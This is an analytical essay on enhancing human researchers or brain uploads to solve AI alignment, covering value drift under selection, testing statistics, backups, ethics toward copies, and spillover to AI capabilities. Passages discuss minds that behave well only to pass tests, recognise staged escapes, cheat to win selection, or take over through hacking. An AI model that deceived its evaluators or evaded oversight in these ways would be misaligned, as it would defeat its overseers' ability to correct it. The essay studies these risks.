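The laboratory copies the winner 1,000 times, makes new edits and repeats the test. If each round of edits produces as much variation as the last, ten rounds lower Ines's concern for others by about 3.2 standard deviations. If the edited copies differ from each other as much as people do, and Ines started out average, only about one person in 1,700 cares less about others than she now does. Gentler edits would reduce this loss and the gain in ability by the same proportion.

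The correlation may well be negative. A copy who cares that the laboratory will delete 999 of the 1,000 may spend part of the test worrying about the others, while one who doesn't care can concentrate. A copy willing to cheat also has a better chance of winning. The test would favour indifference and dishonesty even if neither made anyone a better researcher.

Even a correlation of zero wouldn't make her safe, because her concern would still drift at random. After ten rounds, it would typically have moved about 3.2 standard deviations up or down, as much as the average loss in the example. The chance that it ends up more than one standard deviation below where it started is about 38% with no correlation and about 76% with a correlation of −0.1.

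The figures are also based on the assumption that the average edit does no harm. In the next table, we assume instead that a typical edit lowers the score by two standard deviations but doesn't change concern for others on average.

| Copies in each round | Gain in score if the average edit is harmless | Gain if it lowers the score by 2 | Concern lost per unit of score gained, if edits are harmful |
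|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.46 | No gain |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.24 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.86 | 0.17 |

When edits are harmless, concern falls by 0.1 units for each unit of score gained, however many copies there are. When edits are harmful, the experimenter needs more rounds to reach the same ability, and her selection reduces concern in each round. The brain's fragility therefore makes this drift worse. It also gives a large search an advantage over a small one, which favours whoever has the most computers. If one upload needs 10,000 to 40,000 advanced chips, as estimated, running 1,000 copies at once would take 10 million to 40 million chips.

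If the laboratory could measure concern for others, it could correct most of this by discarding the half of the copies who cared least and then choosing the best researcher among the remaining 500. In the version with harmless edits, this would give up only about a tenth of the gain in score, and concern would rise instead of falling. But it would protect only the traits that the laboratory thought to measure and could measure reliably, and her other values would keep drifting.

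### An intelligence explosion that begins with a person

According to one online analysis, if uploads arrived before AGI and improved themselves rapidly by this kind of search, their values would probably change greatly, because the people selecting for intelligence wouldn't know what else they were selecting. A careless search would probably produce a superintelligence hostile or indifferent to people, much as building a badly designed AI would.

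Ideally, the uploads might become smart enough to improve themselves without further drift before their values have changed too much. The analysis suggests two ways to make this more likely. One is to wait a long time between generations, so that each improved upload can study the search and make the next round safer. The other is to stop early, when the uploads are somewhat smarter than any human but still recognisably humane, and have them design an aligned AI from scratch. The second approach is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares now propose for biological enhancement.

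In the running example, stopping after two rounds would limit the average loss of concern to about 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 after ten. With harmless edits, the score would already have risen 6.5 standard deviations. If the edited copies varied as much as people do, that gain would be enormous and a strong reason to stop there.

Stopping is difficult if anyone else can continue. A group that waited a year between rounds would lose to one that waited a week. The analysis therefore concludes that strict regulation or a monopoly would be safer than letting everyone use the technology. It acknowledges that people who are more afraid of bad actors than of accidents may disagree. A monopoly would also leave a single organisation to decide whether to stop, and stopping might require it to give up great power.

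The search also tends to be run by the wrong people. It would create large numbers of psychologically broken copies. In the example, ten rounds would produce 10,000 copies, and the laboratory would delete 9,990 of them, many after they had suffered. An upload who found this horrifying would refuse, so only those who weren't troubled by it would go ahead. Their willingness to create minds in distress is a bad sign, because everyone is relying on their concern for others. Willingness to delete copies doesn't prove that an upload is careless, since she may believe that she survives as long as one copy does.

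According to the analysis, uploads would still probably be safer than an AI built from scratch. An AI's values would most likely be either right or completely wrong. Uploads start with human values, and a superintelligent upload whose values were partly corrupted might create a future much worse than the best possible one but much better than extinction. It could also be slightly more likely than an AI to cause an outcome worse than extinction, because people are capable of malice.

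A commenter thought this greatly underestimated the danger, because a random search seemed likely to produce a mind that still wanted people around and still enjoyed power or cruelty, but had lost its compassion. The author replied that the danger depends on how values change. If Ines keeps everything she cares about but gives some of it slightly more weight, a superintelligent Ines might have enough resources to satisfy nearly all of it. If she loses one value completely, greater power makes the result worse.

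This distinction is useful, but it doesn't justify the optimistic view. The selection in the example weakens concern for others a little in every round, and a value with almost no weight is not much different from one that has disappeared. Values can also conflict directly, as compassion and cruelty do, and then no amount of resources can satisfy both.

Others doubt that there would be an explosion. One participant in the mailing-list discussion *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?* expected that making uploads more intelligent would be slow compared with the pace of life in a society of uploads. Uploads could get more brainpower sooner by running more copies of themselves or running faster. No single upload would then be likely to get far ahead of the others, although a very large group of copies of one person might.

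The main reason to expect slow progress is that research ability takes time to test. If each copy needs a month to attempt a hard problem, ten rounds of editing and testing take ten months of the copies' own time. At a hundred times human speed, that is about three days for everyone else, so the change would look very sudden to them. An unedited upload running at the same speed would have the full ten months to watch what was happening. Uploads could therefore supervise this process much better than ordinary people could, provided that some stayed unedited and had the authority to stop it.

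### Why an age of uploads would not last

In her talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that the situation would be unstable even if uploads behaved well and nobody ran such a search. If human researchers can eventually design AGI, uploaded researchers can do it faster, so an age of uploads ends either with AGI or with some lasting halt to research. A group of copies might also take over by economic means or by hacking, and competition might gradually remove the values people care about. Salamon lists four more permanent outcomes: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion, and an uncontrolled one.

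Uploads would be a stage on the way to something else, and she thinks passing through that stage would probably make a good outcome more likely. It would provide extra thinking time, and because uploads would have familiar human minds, people could prepare many of the safety measures in advance. Uploads might live for centuries and so take the distant future more seriously. They would also have lived through one radical technological change, so they might find it easier to believe in another.

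Another benefit is that computers would seem slower to uploads. Yudkowsky jokes about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months as computers improve. If uploads ran on the same improving computers, they would speed up too. If an experimental AI became twice as fast, an upload who had also doubled her speed could keep track of it as easily as before. But her extra speed wouldn't help her with an AI that had found a cleverer way to think.

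Uploads would also be easier to control. Salamon describes saving a copy of an uploaded person, testing her repeatedly from the same starting point and giving her a carefully limited role. She compares this to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard could watch every inmate, and admits that moral objections might rule out this approach. The same techniques could also help a dictator, and Salamon remarks that "Big Brother" could reset people whenever their goals changed.

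Whether the stage is worth passing through therefore depends on who controls the first uploads and how much time they have. A careful laboratory with a four-year lead could use the uploads to work on alignment and never run the search. If its lead were only a few months, it would be under pressure to edit the uploads, and the main advantage of starting with human beings would begin to disappear.

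### Copies that would die for each other

Shulman (2010) explains how competition could change uploads even if nobody intended it. He defines a *superorganism* as a group of related uploads ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

A superorganism of uploads would have a large economic advantage because its members would accept deletion, which self-interested uploads would try to escape. People do their best work for only part of the day. An upload could save a copy of herself at her most alert, start that copy whenever a short job came in, and delete it when the job was done. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. Members could also agree to be deleted after a limited time so that no copy lived long enough for its values to change.

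Some people might accept these terms already. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought she dies. An upload who held the first view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might believe deletion is death but accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do.

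Shulman then argues that market competition would drive out self-interested uploads. If copying is cheap, owners will make more uploads until wages fall to the cost of the computers that run them. A group that is slightly more productive can then outbid the others for hardware, and self-interested uploads can no longer afford to exist. A country could forbid this, but it would fall behind countries that allowed it. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight, because they could replace their dead from saved copies. They might accept losing 90% of their population in a first strike that destroyed an enemy, which self-interested citizens would consider a catastrophe.

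The same loyalty could reduce some risks. Two rival governments of trusted copies could set up joint inspection teams, watch each other's laboratories and enforce a treaty on dangerous technology. Shulman thinks uploads would have good reason to attempt this, because without an agreement, competition could force everyone to adopt edits that raised productivity but also the risk of insanity or a change of values. But a government able to assign a loyal copy to watch each citizen could protect a democracy or make a tyranny permanent. He suggests selecting and shaping the first uploads carefully, since later groups might inherit their character.

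Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain in a large group. The parts of one brain usually share most of their values, while families share fewer and nations hardly any. If uploads follow this pattern, their loyalty would be strong in a team but weaken as the group grew to a whole world. Shulman seems to treat values as a small file that any number of minds could easily store. Hanson doubts that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a large mind. When copies adapt to different work, their values may change along with their skills, and the differences may be hard to find and correct.

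He also thinks frequent deletion would reduce innovation. Suppose one copy of Ines spends a year on logic and another spends it on neuroscience. It may be impossible to merge what they learned into a single mind. A group that keeps restarting from one saved version must then either lose most of this knowledge or choose a version that is fairly good at everything but not an expert in any field. Property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits of cooperation without such extreme loyalty. Before copying herself, an upload could even agree that each copy would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

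Hanson makes a good case against superorganisms that span the world, but he doesn't rule out smaller ones. He concedes that copies with the same intensive training could agree on values and work together somewhat more easily. A few thousand copies of one loyal and talented person might be enough to dominate a laboratory or an army, especially if everyone else was slow to notice. His point about innovation is also a problem for alignment research, which needs new ideas. Frequent resets might keep Ines's values fixed, but they would erase much of what she had learned about alignment.

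A population's values could also change without any individual's values changing. *Whole brain emulation*, an encyclopaedia-style entry, notes that the values of the most-copied uploads could come to dominate. Suppose 1% of uploads are happy to copy themselves freely and double in number every month, while the other 99% have doubts and double every two months. The eager copiers would make up 56% of the population after fourteen months and almost 98% after two years. This shift could happen even if each upload passed every test of whether she was still the same person.

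Competition over editing could have a similar effect. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* imagined one company that employed only faithful uploads and another that built minds able to hold a million items in working memory, whatever this did to their humanity. The commenter expected the second company to win. The author replied that governments could ban reckless changes, or that uploads might learn to improve themselves safely at little extra cost. The ban would need the same kind of enforcement as the agreement to stop the search early. Nobody yet knows how to make self-improvement safe at little extra cost, and the post calls the problem very hard.

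In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that people should accept a good deal of change in digital minds' values. He says human cultures already drift, and he sees no reason to expect digital minds to naturally drift at very different rates once their faster pace of life is taken into account. They would also face stronger selection, which might remove harmful habits that rich societies now tolerate. He warns that strict control could amount to slavery, which might end in revolt. He would let digital minds change their values about as much as people would have changed theirs anyway, even if the change came much sooner.

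Speed matters more than this suggests if the uploads are meant to solve alignment. At a hundred times human speed, they would go through two centuries of cultural change in two years, while the people waiting for their answer would hardly have changed.

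## Can testing, backups and outside review make it safe?

Ines's laboratory could supervise her forty changes. It could save a backup before each one, try the change on a copy, ask unaltered people to judge the result, and wait before making the next. It could also enhance several different people, or forbid edits to a mind and allow only running it faster or making more copies of it. Most of these safeguards work only if somebody notices that something has gone wrong.

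### Restoring a backup

A backup protects well against a breakdown that people notice quickly. If Ines's sixth change makes her paranoid, the laboratory can stop her and restart the version it saved after the fifth, which surgeons can't do for a living volunteer.

But a backup restores only Ines. If she has already designed an AI that another laboratory is building, that laboratory will still have the design after she is restored. Restoring her also erases everything she has learned since the backup was made. And somebody has to decide that she needs restoring. Her colleagues won't decide that if they mistake her new indifference to strangers for good concentration, and an upload who controls her own computer can refuse.

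Slow breakdowns make it hard to know which backup to use. Suppose Ines makes one change a year by her own clock and becomes paranoid just after the eighth. If this kind of breakdown can take up to five years to appear, any of the last six changes could be the cause. To be sure of removing it, the laboratory would have to restart the backup made before all six, and she would lose five years of work.

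### What a trial without failures proves

Surgeons also have to judge the safety of procedures that have never gone wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind those who report no complications that some may still occur. The rule they recommend is that if something has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

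The rule comes from asking how large a risk could be and still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. If each of 300 independent trials has a risk *p* of failure, the chance that none of them fails is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰,

which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.01. So 300 trials without a failure put the risk below about 1%. If Ines then makes ten changes that each carry a 1% risk, her chance of at least one failure is

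1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

This upper limit is right if the laboratory has tested one change and assumes that nine others are equally risky, but it is much too pessimistic if each of the ten has passed its own trial. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several of these limits makes the result even more pessimistic. If all ten risks really were 1%, at least one of the ten trials would almost certainly have had a failure.

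It is better to test the whole series. If each person has a chance *S* of getting through all ten changes, the chance that 300 people all do so is *S*³⁰⁰, so a clean record would put the risk of the entire series below about 1%. If 29 volunteers all made forty changes without a breakdown, the risk of that series would be below about 10%, whereas showing that a single change is safe enough to make forty times would take 1,140 volunteers. But the laboratory would then have 29 people as altered as Ines, so if such people are dangerous, the trial would already have created the danger. Ines also designs her later changes herself, and no two volunteers would design the same forty.

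These limits are not best guesses of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from what one actually believed before the trial and updating on the results, because a deliberately cautious figure can backfire in later calculations. Someone who began by treating every possible level of risk as equally likely would, after 300 trials without a failure, put the chance of failure in the next one at 1 in 302, or 0.33%. Another standard starting assumption, also meant to be neutral, gives about half that. A reader persuaded by Yudkowsky's argument about the brain's fragility would start with a higher estimate and so end with a higher one.

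### Why copies are poor substitutes for people

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, part of a statistics textbook, explains that the rule also requires independent trials with a constant risk. Copies of one person don't meet this condition. Suppose that 10% of people have a hidden weakness that makes a certain change drive them mad, and everyone else tolerates it. Among 300 different volunteers, about 30 would break down. If the laboratory instead tested 300 copies of one person, there would be a 90% chance that she lacked the weakness and all 300 stayed well. That result would provide almost no evidence about how the change affects anyone else.

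Even a trial on a varied group of people may reveal little about a particular subgroup. The rule applies to subgroups too, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which explains how drug-safety specialists use it. If only 30 of the 300 volunteers had a parent with bipolar disorder and none of those 30 were harmed, the risk for people like them could still be up to 10%.

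Copies of Ines are the better test for her own next change, because she needs to know how her brain will react, not how most brains do. But each change alters her brain, so copies that tolerated the fifth change don't show how she will react to the tenth. The copies would also share any flaw that develops too slowly to show up in the trial, so they and Ines might all fail at about the same age.

### Breakdowns that take years

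In 2009 Yudkowsky warned that testing a change on a branch of yourself might miss madness that took time to develop. The same problem arises with medicines. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a report of no harm means little until readers know how carefully the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long.

Head injuries show how long psychiatric harm can take to appear. *Patient Characterization Protocols for Psychophysiological Studies of Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a follow-up of 40 people with severe injuries, eight of whom developed a psychotic disorder. Two became ill within five months and the other six after one to six years. Kato, Tsujii and colleagues (2025), in *A case of late‐onset psychosis secondary to traumatic brain injury*, cite a larger case series in which 38% of patients became psychotic within a year and 36% only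 after five years. Their own patient had his first known symptoms 19 years after fracturing his skull, though he also had bipolar disorder and they couldn't rule out his epilepsy medicine as the cause.

Other evidence suggests shorter delays. *Characteristics of Psychotic Disorder Due to Traumatic Brain Injury* analyses 69 published cases, and in most of them symptoms began within two years of the injury. A head injury is much cruder than a planned edit, so we can't use any of these figures to predict what would happen to Ines. But a brain that seems well after six months could still develop problems later.

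Suppose only a quarter of breakdowns appear within six months, as in the group of 40. If 300 people complete a six-month trial without a breakdown, the risk of an early breakdown is below 1%, but the total risk could be 4%. For someone who makes ten such changes, the total risk could be about 34%.

Uploads could be tested faster than living volunteers if a breakdown depends on how long the altered brain has been running. A copy running at a hundred times human speed could get through six years of observation in 22 days. Testing reprogenetics would take more than six years, because most schizophrenia appears between the ages of 16 and 25, according to *Hippocampal atrophy is associated with psychotic symptom severity following traumatic brain injury*. Researchers couldn't rule out that danger until the first enhanced children were in their mid-twenties.

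Long waits between small changes would therefore catch many slow breakdowns and make it easier to tell which change was to blame. But if Ines waited six years after each of her forty changes, she would live through another 240 years, nearly twice the longest human life on record. The laboratory could avoid this by pausing her while a copy lived through each wait. Small steps help much less against gradual drift in her values, because the people checking her may accept each small shift.

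### Who could judge the result?

Unaltered reviewers are meant to catch what Ines can't see in herself. After three changes to her mind, they probably could. If she proposed that an aligned AI should sometimes overrule what people say they want, the reviewers could follow her reasons and judge them. After thirty changes, she might make the same proposal with an argument that none of them could follow. They might not be able to tell whether she had understood something about human welfare that they had missed or had stopped valuing people's freedom to choose.

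Suppose one in ten of an enhanced researcher's proposals comes from altered values. If reviewers reject 90% of those and approve 90% of the sound ones, only about 1% of the approved proposals will come from altered values. If she becomes so much more capable than the reviewers that they can only guess, approving half of all her proposals, that share rises to 10% and they also reject half of the sound ones. They could reject everything they don't understand, but they would risk losing the answers they enhanced her to find.

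Testers could watch what she does instead of checking her arguments, but she might behave well only to pass. The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds a brain emulation called Emma and tests her values before releasing her. Emma could behave well just to get out, as a prisoner can obey the rules without sharing the prison's aims, so the company tricks her into thinking she has escaped and watches what she does. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. After enough rounds, she may pass because her values have improved or because the adjustments have made her better at passing. An upload cleverer than her testers might also recognise a fake escape, or behave well out of caution because she suspects that any chance to escape could be a test.

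Developers of advanced AI have the same difficulty, since they may be unable to tell whether a system that disagrees with them is wiser or is pursuing something else. Enhancement starts from a better position, because Ines's colleagues knew her for years and there is no gap in ability at first. But that advantage shrinks with every change, and after forty changes they may know little more about her aims than developers know about an AI's. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, argues that emulations could still greatly speed up research before anyone fully trusts them, though supervision would slow them down.

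Ines's old backups could act as reviewers. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people could preserve entire human minds and ask them what they think of later choices. The laboratory could wake the copy of Ines saved before her first change and give her as many subjective years as she needed to study a proposal. That copy would have the original values and more patience than any outside reviewer, but she might still be unable to follow the proposal. The version from just before the latest change would understand nearly all of it, but would also share nearly all of the drift. Each version could explain the proposal to the one before it, back to the original, but a bad argument might also get through this process if it was persuasive enough.

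### Several people, or no edits at all

Enhancing several people protects against anything that goes wrong in only one of them. Suppose an enhancement has a 10% chance of giving a person dangerous values, and five people who undergo it decide everything by majority vote. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least three of them end up with dangerous values is about 0.9%.

The risks would probably not be independent if all five people made the same change. Suppose half of each person's 10% risk comes from a flaw in the change itself that would affect everyone. The chance of a bad majority then rises to about 5%. The five would also agree with each other, and outsiders could easily take this as a sign that all was well. Using different enhancement methods would help, but the laboratory would then have to test each one separately.

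Forbidding edits avoids most of the testing problem, because the design of an unaltered human brain has already had billions of trials. The laboratory would still have to check that the emulation was accurate. Copies could also gain too much power, and a group of fast uploads could grow apart from everyone else. Even without edits, running a mind faster takes it outside the range that human life has tested. If Ines is forty when the laboratory scans her, at a hundred times human speed she will reach the equivalent of age 120 in less than ten months. Nobody knows how a human mind would cope with much more than 120 years of memories, even on hardware that doesn't age. Returning her to an earlier state would solve this, but she would forget the work she had done since then.

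The main weakness of this safeguard is that it may not help enough. Ines asked for her first edit because she was still stuck after a hundred times more thinking. More copies would help if the problem could be divided up, or if the copies happened to try different ideas. They would help much less if alignment needs a thought she can't have.

### The circle

The friendly AI that Yudkowsky wanted to build first would need none of these safeguards. It could adjust all the parts of a brain that depend on each other and judge each change by the person's own values. He imagined it doing this without simulating the person in enough detail to create another person, so nobody would have to live through failed changes.

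This makes the plan for Ines circular even if nobody needs a friendly AI to control her, because the safest way to enhance her would be to first have the AI she is meant to help build.

People can sometimes get around a circle like this. Early engineers had no precise machine tools, so they used rough ones to make slightly better ones and repeated the process. That worked because they could check each new tool with a straight edge or gauge whose accuracy didn't depend on the older tool. Ines could improve herself in the same way if somebody had an independent measure of her values. The closest thing is the judgement of unaltered people, which becomes less useful as she improves.

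An AI much weaker than the one Yudkowsky described might also help, for example by predicting the effects of small edits without having any aims of its own. But an AI that people could trust to redesign a whole mind safely could probably do alignment research itself, so people would need Ines less.

A single modest enhancement largely avoids this circularity. Unenhanced doctors would choose the change, test it on several hundred different people, wait six years and make no further changes. The enhanced people would be a little more able than their colleagues, who could still follow most of their arguments, and nobody would use an altered mind to design the next alteration. Embryo selection within the normal human range has a further advantage, since many people already live healthy lives at the level of intelligence it aims for.

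The modest gain avoids the circularity for good only if it is enough. If the enhanced researchers are still stuck after ten years, they will have the same reason for a second change that Ines had, and their own enhanced judgement will help decide whether it is safe.

### What would the laboratory owe the copies?

Testing a change on a copy of Ines protects her but puts the copy at risk. If the copy goes mad, the laboratory must repair her, suspend her, delete her or leave her suffering. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg said that if brain emulation is possible, an emulation could plausibly have a mind and moral rights. Gizmodo notes that other people could copy, edit or erase an emulation in an instant.

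Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company that made Emma may wrong her, including suffering, deception, confinement and destruction. By ordinary moral standards, destroying a person seriously wrongs them unless there is a special reason, such as self-defence. Bradley and Saad don't think the company can claim self-defence, because many of the versions it deletes are too confused to threaten anyone, and the company knowingly created whatever danger the others pose.

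Unlike Emma, Ines was an adult who could read the plan and volunteer. Emma is a blend of thousands of people's brain scans, so she could not agree to anything before she existed. This difference answers one of Bradley and Saad's objections to relying on consent, but they have others. Consent has to be informed, and some of the tests work only if the copy doesn't know about them. Ines could agree in advance to some deception, as people in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo, but she can't know beforehand what it is like to be a failed copy. Bradley and Saad also argue that consent needs stronger evidence when the treatment is mainly for somebody else's benefit, as when a person offers a kidney to a stranger.

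The hardest case is a copy who remembers agreeing that the laboratory could delete her if the edit failed, but who now wants to live. People in medical trials can normally withdraw whenever they like. Bradley and Saad warn that if a mind is changing drastically, agreement at one stage doesn't guarantee agreement later. To honour her wish, the laboratory would have to keep her running on a computer for as long as she wanted. If it deleted her, it would be treating her past self's consent as more important than her own refusal.

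Suspending failed copies is better than deleting them, since somebody may later learn how to cure them, and a stored file uses far less computing power than a running mind. But Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroyed the backups. A company that promised to keep them could go bankrupt. A suspended copy also can't complain, so the laboratory could postpone her cure forever.

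Thorough testing makes the moral problem worse. If the laboratory tried each of forty changes on 300 copies and then deleted them, it would delete 12,000 copies. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to give an emulation like Emma at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They think it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary person's. If that chance is 1%, deleting 12,000 copies is as bad in expectation as killing 120 people, and if it is 50%, it is as bad as killing 6,000. Long trials can catch slow breakdowns, but they also make deletion harder to excuse, because a copy deleted after six years would lose the thoughts and friendships of those years.

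The laboratory might reply that losing a few thousand copies is justified if it saves everyone from a dangerous AI. Bradley and Saad accept that this defence could succeed in principle, but they are sceptical because people have often used the greater good to excuse atrocities against outsiders. They are also wary of the argument that a less ethical rival would otherwise succeed first. If every laboratory acted on that argument, each would give the others more reason to fear it. The laboratory also could not make amends by giving the successful Ines a wonderful life, because that would do nothing for the copies it had deleted.

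A programme for living volunteers would avoid most of these wrongs, because it would not delete people when a treatment failed. But it also could not restore them from a backup, and the people running it would owe lifelong care to anyone it harmed.

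## Would it speed up dangerous AI more than alignment?

Even if every enhanced person stays sane and decent, the programme could backfire. Some of them might take jobs building more capable AI, and the research that made them smarter might show AI companies how to copy what the brain does. Either way, dangerous AI could arrive sooner, leaving less time to solve alignment.

### Where the extra intelligence would go

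In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can think of why enhancement might raise the risk from AGI. He still favours enhancement, and says he doesn't believe many of the reasons as he presents them, though some seriously concern him. He also considers the harder case, in which anyone who wants enhancement can have it. He thinks that limiting it to people of good character would be largely impractical and hard to justify.

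Benson-Tilsen loosely divides *capabilities research*, which is work that makes AI more able, into two kinds. "Red" research scales up ideas that already work, using huge data centres and a great deal of money. "Blue" research looks for new ideas, which people can do with ordinary computers and conversation. He thinks Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given time, while Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

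Enhancement would directly help Blue research more than Red research, because Blue research depends on difficult ideas. Very intelligent people may also be drawn to Blue research if they like ambitious technical puzzles. Red research depends more on chips and money, but it can use its money to hire enhanced people. Red research has kept attracting recruits despite public warnings that AGI could kill everyone, and children with enhanced intelligence would grow up aware of both those warnings and the salaries it offers. AI companies might also hurry for fear that enhanced people would replace or stop them.

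Extra brainpower may help alignment much less than it helps capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can see what current systems do badly, try many fixes and find out which ones work. They can also combine a new training method with many existing designs, so one success leads to others. Progress in alignment often consists of learning that a whole class of solutions fails. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the P versus NP problem in computer science, where researchers have proved that several plausible kinds of proof cannot work. A newcomer who doesn't know those results will probably spend years on a method that is bound to fail.

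Alignment is therefore harder to divide among many people. Suppose that researchers can share out 90% of the work on AGI but only 30% of the work on alignment, and must do the rest one step after another. With ten times as many researchers, the AGI work would take

0.1 + 0.9 / 10 = 0.19

of the original time, so it would go about 5.3 times as fast. Alignment would take 0.7 + 0.3 / 10 = 0.73 of the original time, so it would go only 1.4 times as fast. The shares are invented, but with any similar shares, making a thousand copies of Ines would help capabilities research far more than alignment. Making everyone think twice as fast would be more even-handed, and might even favour alignment, because a training run takes just as long however quickly the researchers think.

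### A race with equal gains

Speeding up alignment and AGI research equally would not be enough if alignment is behind. Suppose that, without enhancement, AGI is ten years away, a solution to alignment is fifteen years away, and a treaty that halts AGI development is eight years away. If enhancement speeds up research but not diplomacy, AGI could arrive before both the treaty and the alignment solution.

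| | AGI possible | Alignment solved | Treaty in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 10 years | 15 years | 8 years |
| All research twice as fast | 5 years | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| AI research twice as fast, alignment four times as fast | 5 years | 3.75 years | 8 years |

Without enhancement, the treaty comes before AGI and gives alignment researchers the time they need. If all research goes twice as fast, AGI still arrives before alignment is solved, and now also before the treaty. To overtake AGI in this example, alignment research has to speed up more than one and a half times as much as AI research does.

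Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why lawmaking might not speed up much. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger, but explaining it takes a lot of work. Politicians need time to understand it, negotiate and deal with other problems, and lobbyists for AI companies would try to slow them down. Most people alive today would also get little or no enhancement.

He adds that even the last row may be too hopeful. An aligned AI powerful enough to end the danger would probably need most of the same technical advances as a dangerous one. People who solved alignment after 3.75 years would therefore have to wait until the fifth year to use the solution, and by then careless rivals could build AGI too. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, similarly expects enhanced people to do better research on both alignment and capabilities, which would leave everyone in roughly the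 same position as before.

The danger is smaller if the treaty comes before enhancement, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Smarter researchers who arrive in year 40 cannot build dangerous AI before a treaty that took effect in year 8, but they could help people evade it. Benson-Tilsen compares this to tax evasion and media piracy, where people who break the rules can become too skilled for the authorities to stop. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its chips and electricity use, but they would struggle to find three brilliant people working on a theory at home. During a pause, enhancement would therefore do most of its harm through Blue research, especially if someone discovered how to build AGI with far fewer chips.

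Enhanced people might also be better at seeing why they shouldn't build AGI, or at persuading others not to. Nobody has evidence on what they would choose to work on. But many more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so if enhanced researchers divide between the two as their colleagues do, most of those who go into AI will work on capabilities.

### Would society be able to guide them?

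Schools, laws and professional customs have developed around people with ordinary abilities, and Benson-Tilsen worries that they would work less well on enhanced people. Teachers might not know which arguments about AI would convince an enhanced person, and officials might not be able to tell when that person was lying or mistaken. Enhanced people would also have few equals to correct them.

People who choose enhancement may also be unusually willing to break rules. If most countries banned enhancement, the countries that allowed it might also ignore a ban on AGI. Parents who ignored warnings about enhancement might raise children who ignored warnings about AI. The first enhanced people could also form a close group that made the same mistakes together, while everyone else trusted them too much. A bitter dispute over enhancement could also use up the attention and goodwill that governments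 need for an agreement on AI.

These are guesses about human behaviour, and most depend on how the programme is run. A secret clinic would select for reckless people in a way that a legal method used by millions of ordinary parents wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to avoid much of the problem by choosing altruistic volunteers, but that requires restricted access, which Benson-Tilsen considers largely impractical. If he is right, the trusted researchers in a small programme might keep their promises, but a much larger market might still follow, serving people who had made no such promises.

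### What a partial emulation gives away

Brain research could speed up dangerous AI even if no enhanced person worked on it. Salamon warned that the main inputs to whole brain emulation would also help people build brain-like AI. An online essay extends this point to argue that emulation research does more harm than good, although its author favours human enhancement and thinks a finished upload would probably be worth the risk.

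The argument is that researchers will be able to emulate parts of a brain, such as a single neuron over a long period or the cortex of a mouse, long before they can emulate a whole person. Other people could then use those parts without waiting for the rest. They might enlarge an emulated mouse cortex many times, train it like other AI systems, and end up with something powerful that has no human values.

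How brains learn is probably the most useful thing that emulation research could reveal. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that people differ mostly in their wiring, while the rules by which neurons change are mostly shared. If so, an AI company could use those rules without scanning anyone, and it would have what lets a person learn mathematics but not what makes that person care about people.

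The essay's author considers several ways to avoid this problem and rejects them all:

- Researchers could copy a brain without trying to understand it. But a perfect scan is far beyond present technology, so they would have to fill the gaps with models of how neurons work. If they filled them by machine learning, the result might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then become steadily less human.
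- They could leave out the learning rules. But an upload that couldn't learn would be much less useful, and might be no better than a language model.
- They could keep everything secret until the first upload was ready. But the project would need many specialists for many years, and some of them would leave and take what they knew with them.

Much of the case therefore depends on how likely a project is to finish. Suppose an emulation programme has a 10% chance of producing uploads, which would raise the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. It also has a 60% chance of getting only partway, and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected gain from success is 2 points, so the programme does net harm if getting partway lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than 3.3 points. If the chance of success is only 2%, that threshold falls to about 0.7 points.

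One commenter thought that partial emulations would be less useful to AI companies than this implies. Researchers can already inspect every number inside a language model and still don't understand how it thinks, so a detailed recording of a brain might not reveal how the brain thinks either. This is a good reason to doubt that data quickly leads to understanding. But companies have made language models far more capable without understanding them, and they might be able to improve a piece of emulated cortex in the same way.

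### Three routes to AGI

Whether spillover is dangerous also depends on what kind of AI it would replace. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares AI that programmers design from the ground up, brain-like AI and whole brain emulation. Eth ranks emulation as much safer than designed AI and, following Bostrom, ranks brain-like AI as the least safe. Brain-like AI would be messier than a designed system, and so harder to align, and it wouldn't automatically have the compassion that an emulation inherits from a person.

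Bostrom and Eth disagree about what to do. Bostrom expects designed AI to eventually become more powerful than any upload. If uploads came first, people would have to survive their arrival and then that of designed AI, whereas if designed AI came first and went well, the greatest danger would be over. He also points out that a push for emulation might accidentally produce brain-like AI, so it could be better to promote designed AI even if uploads would be safer.

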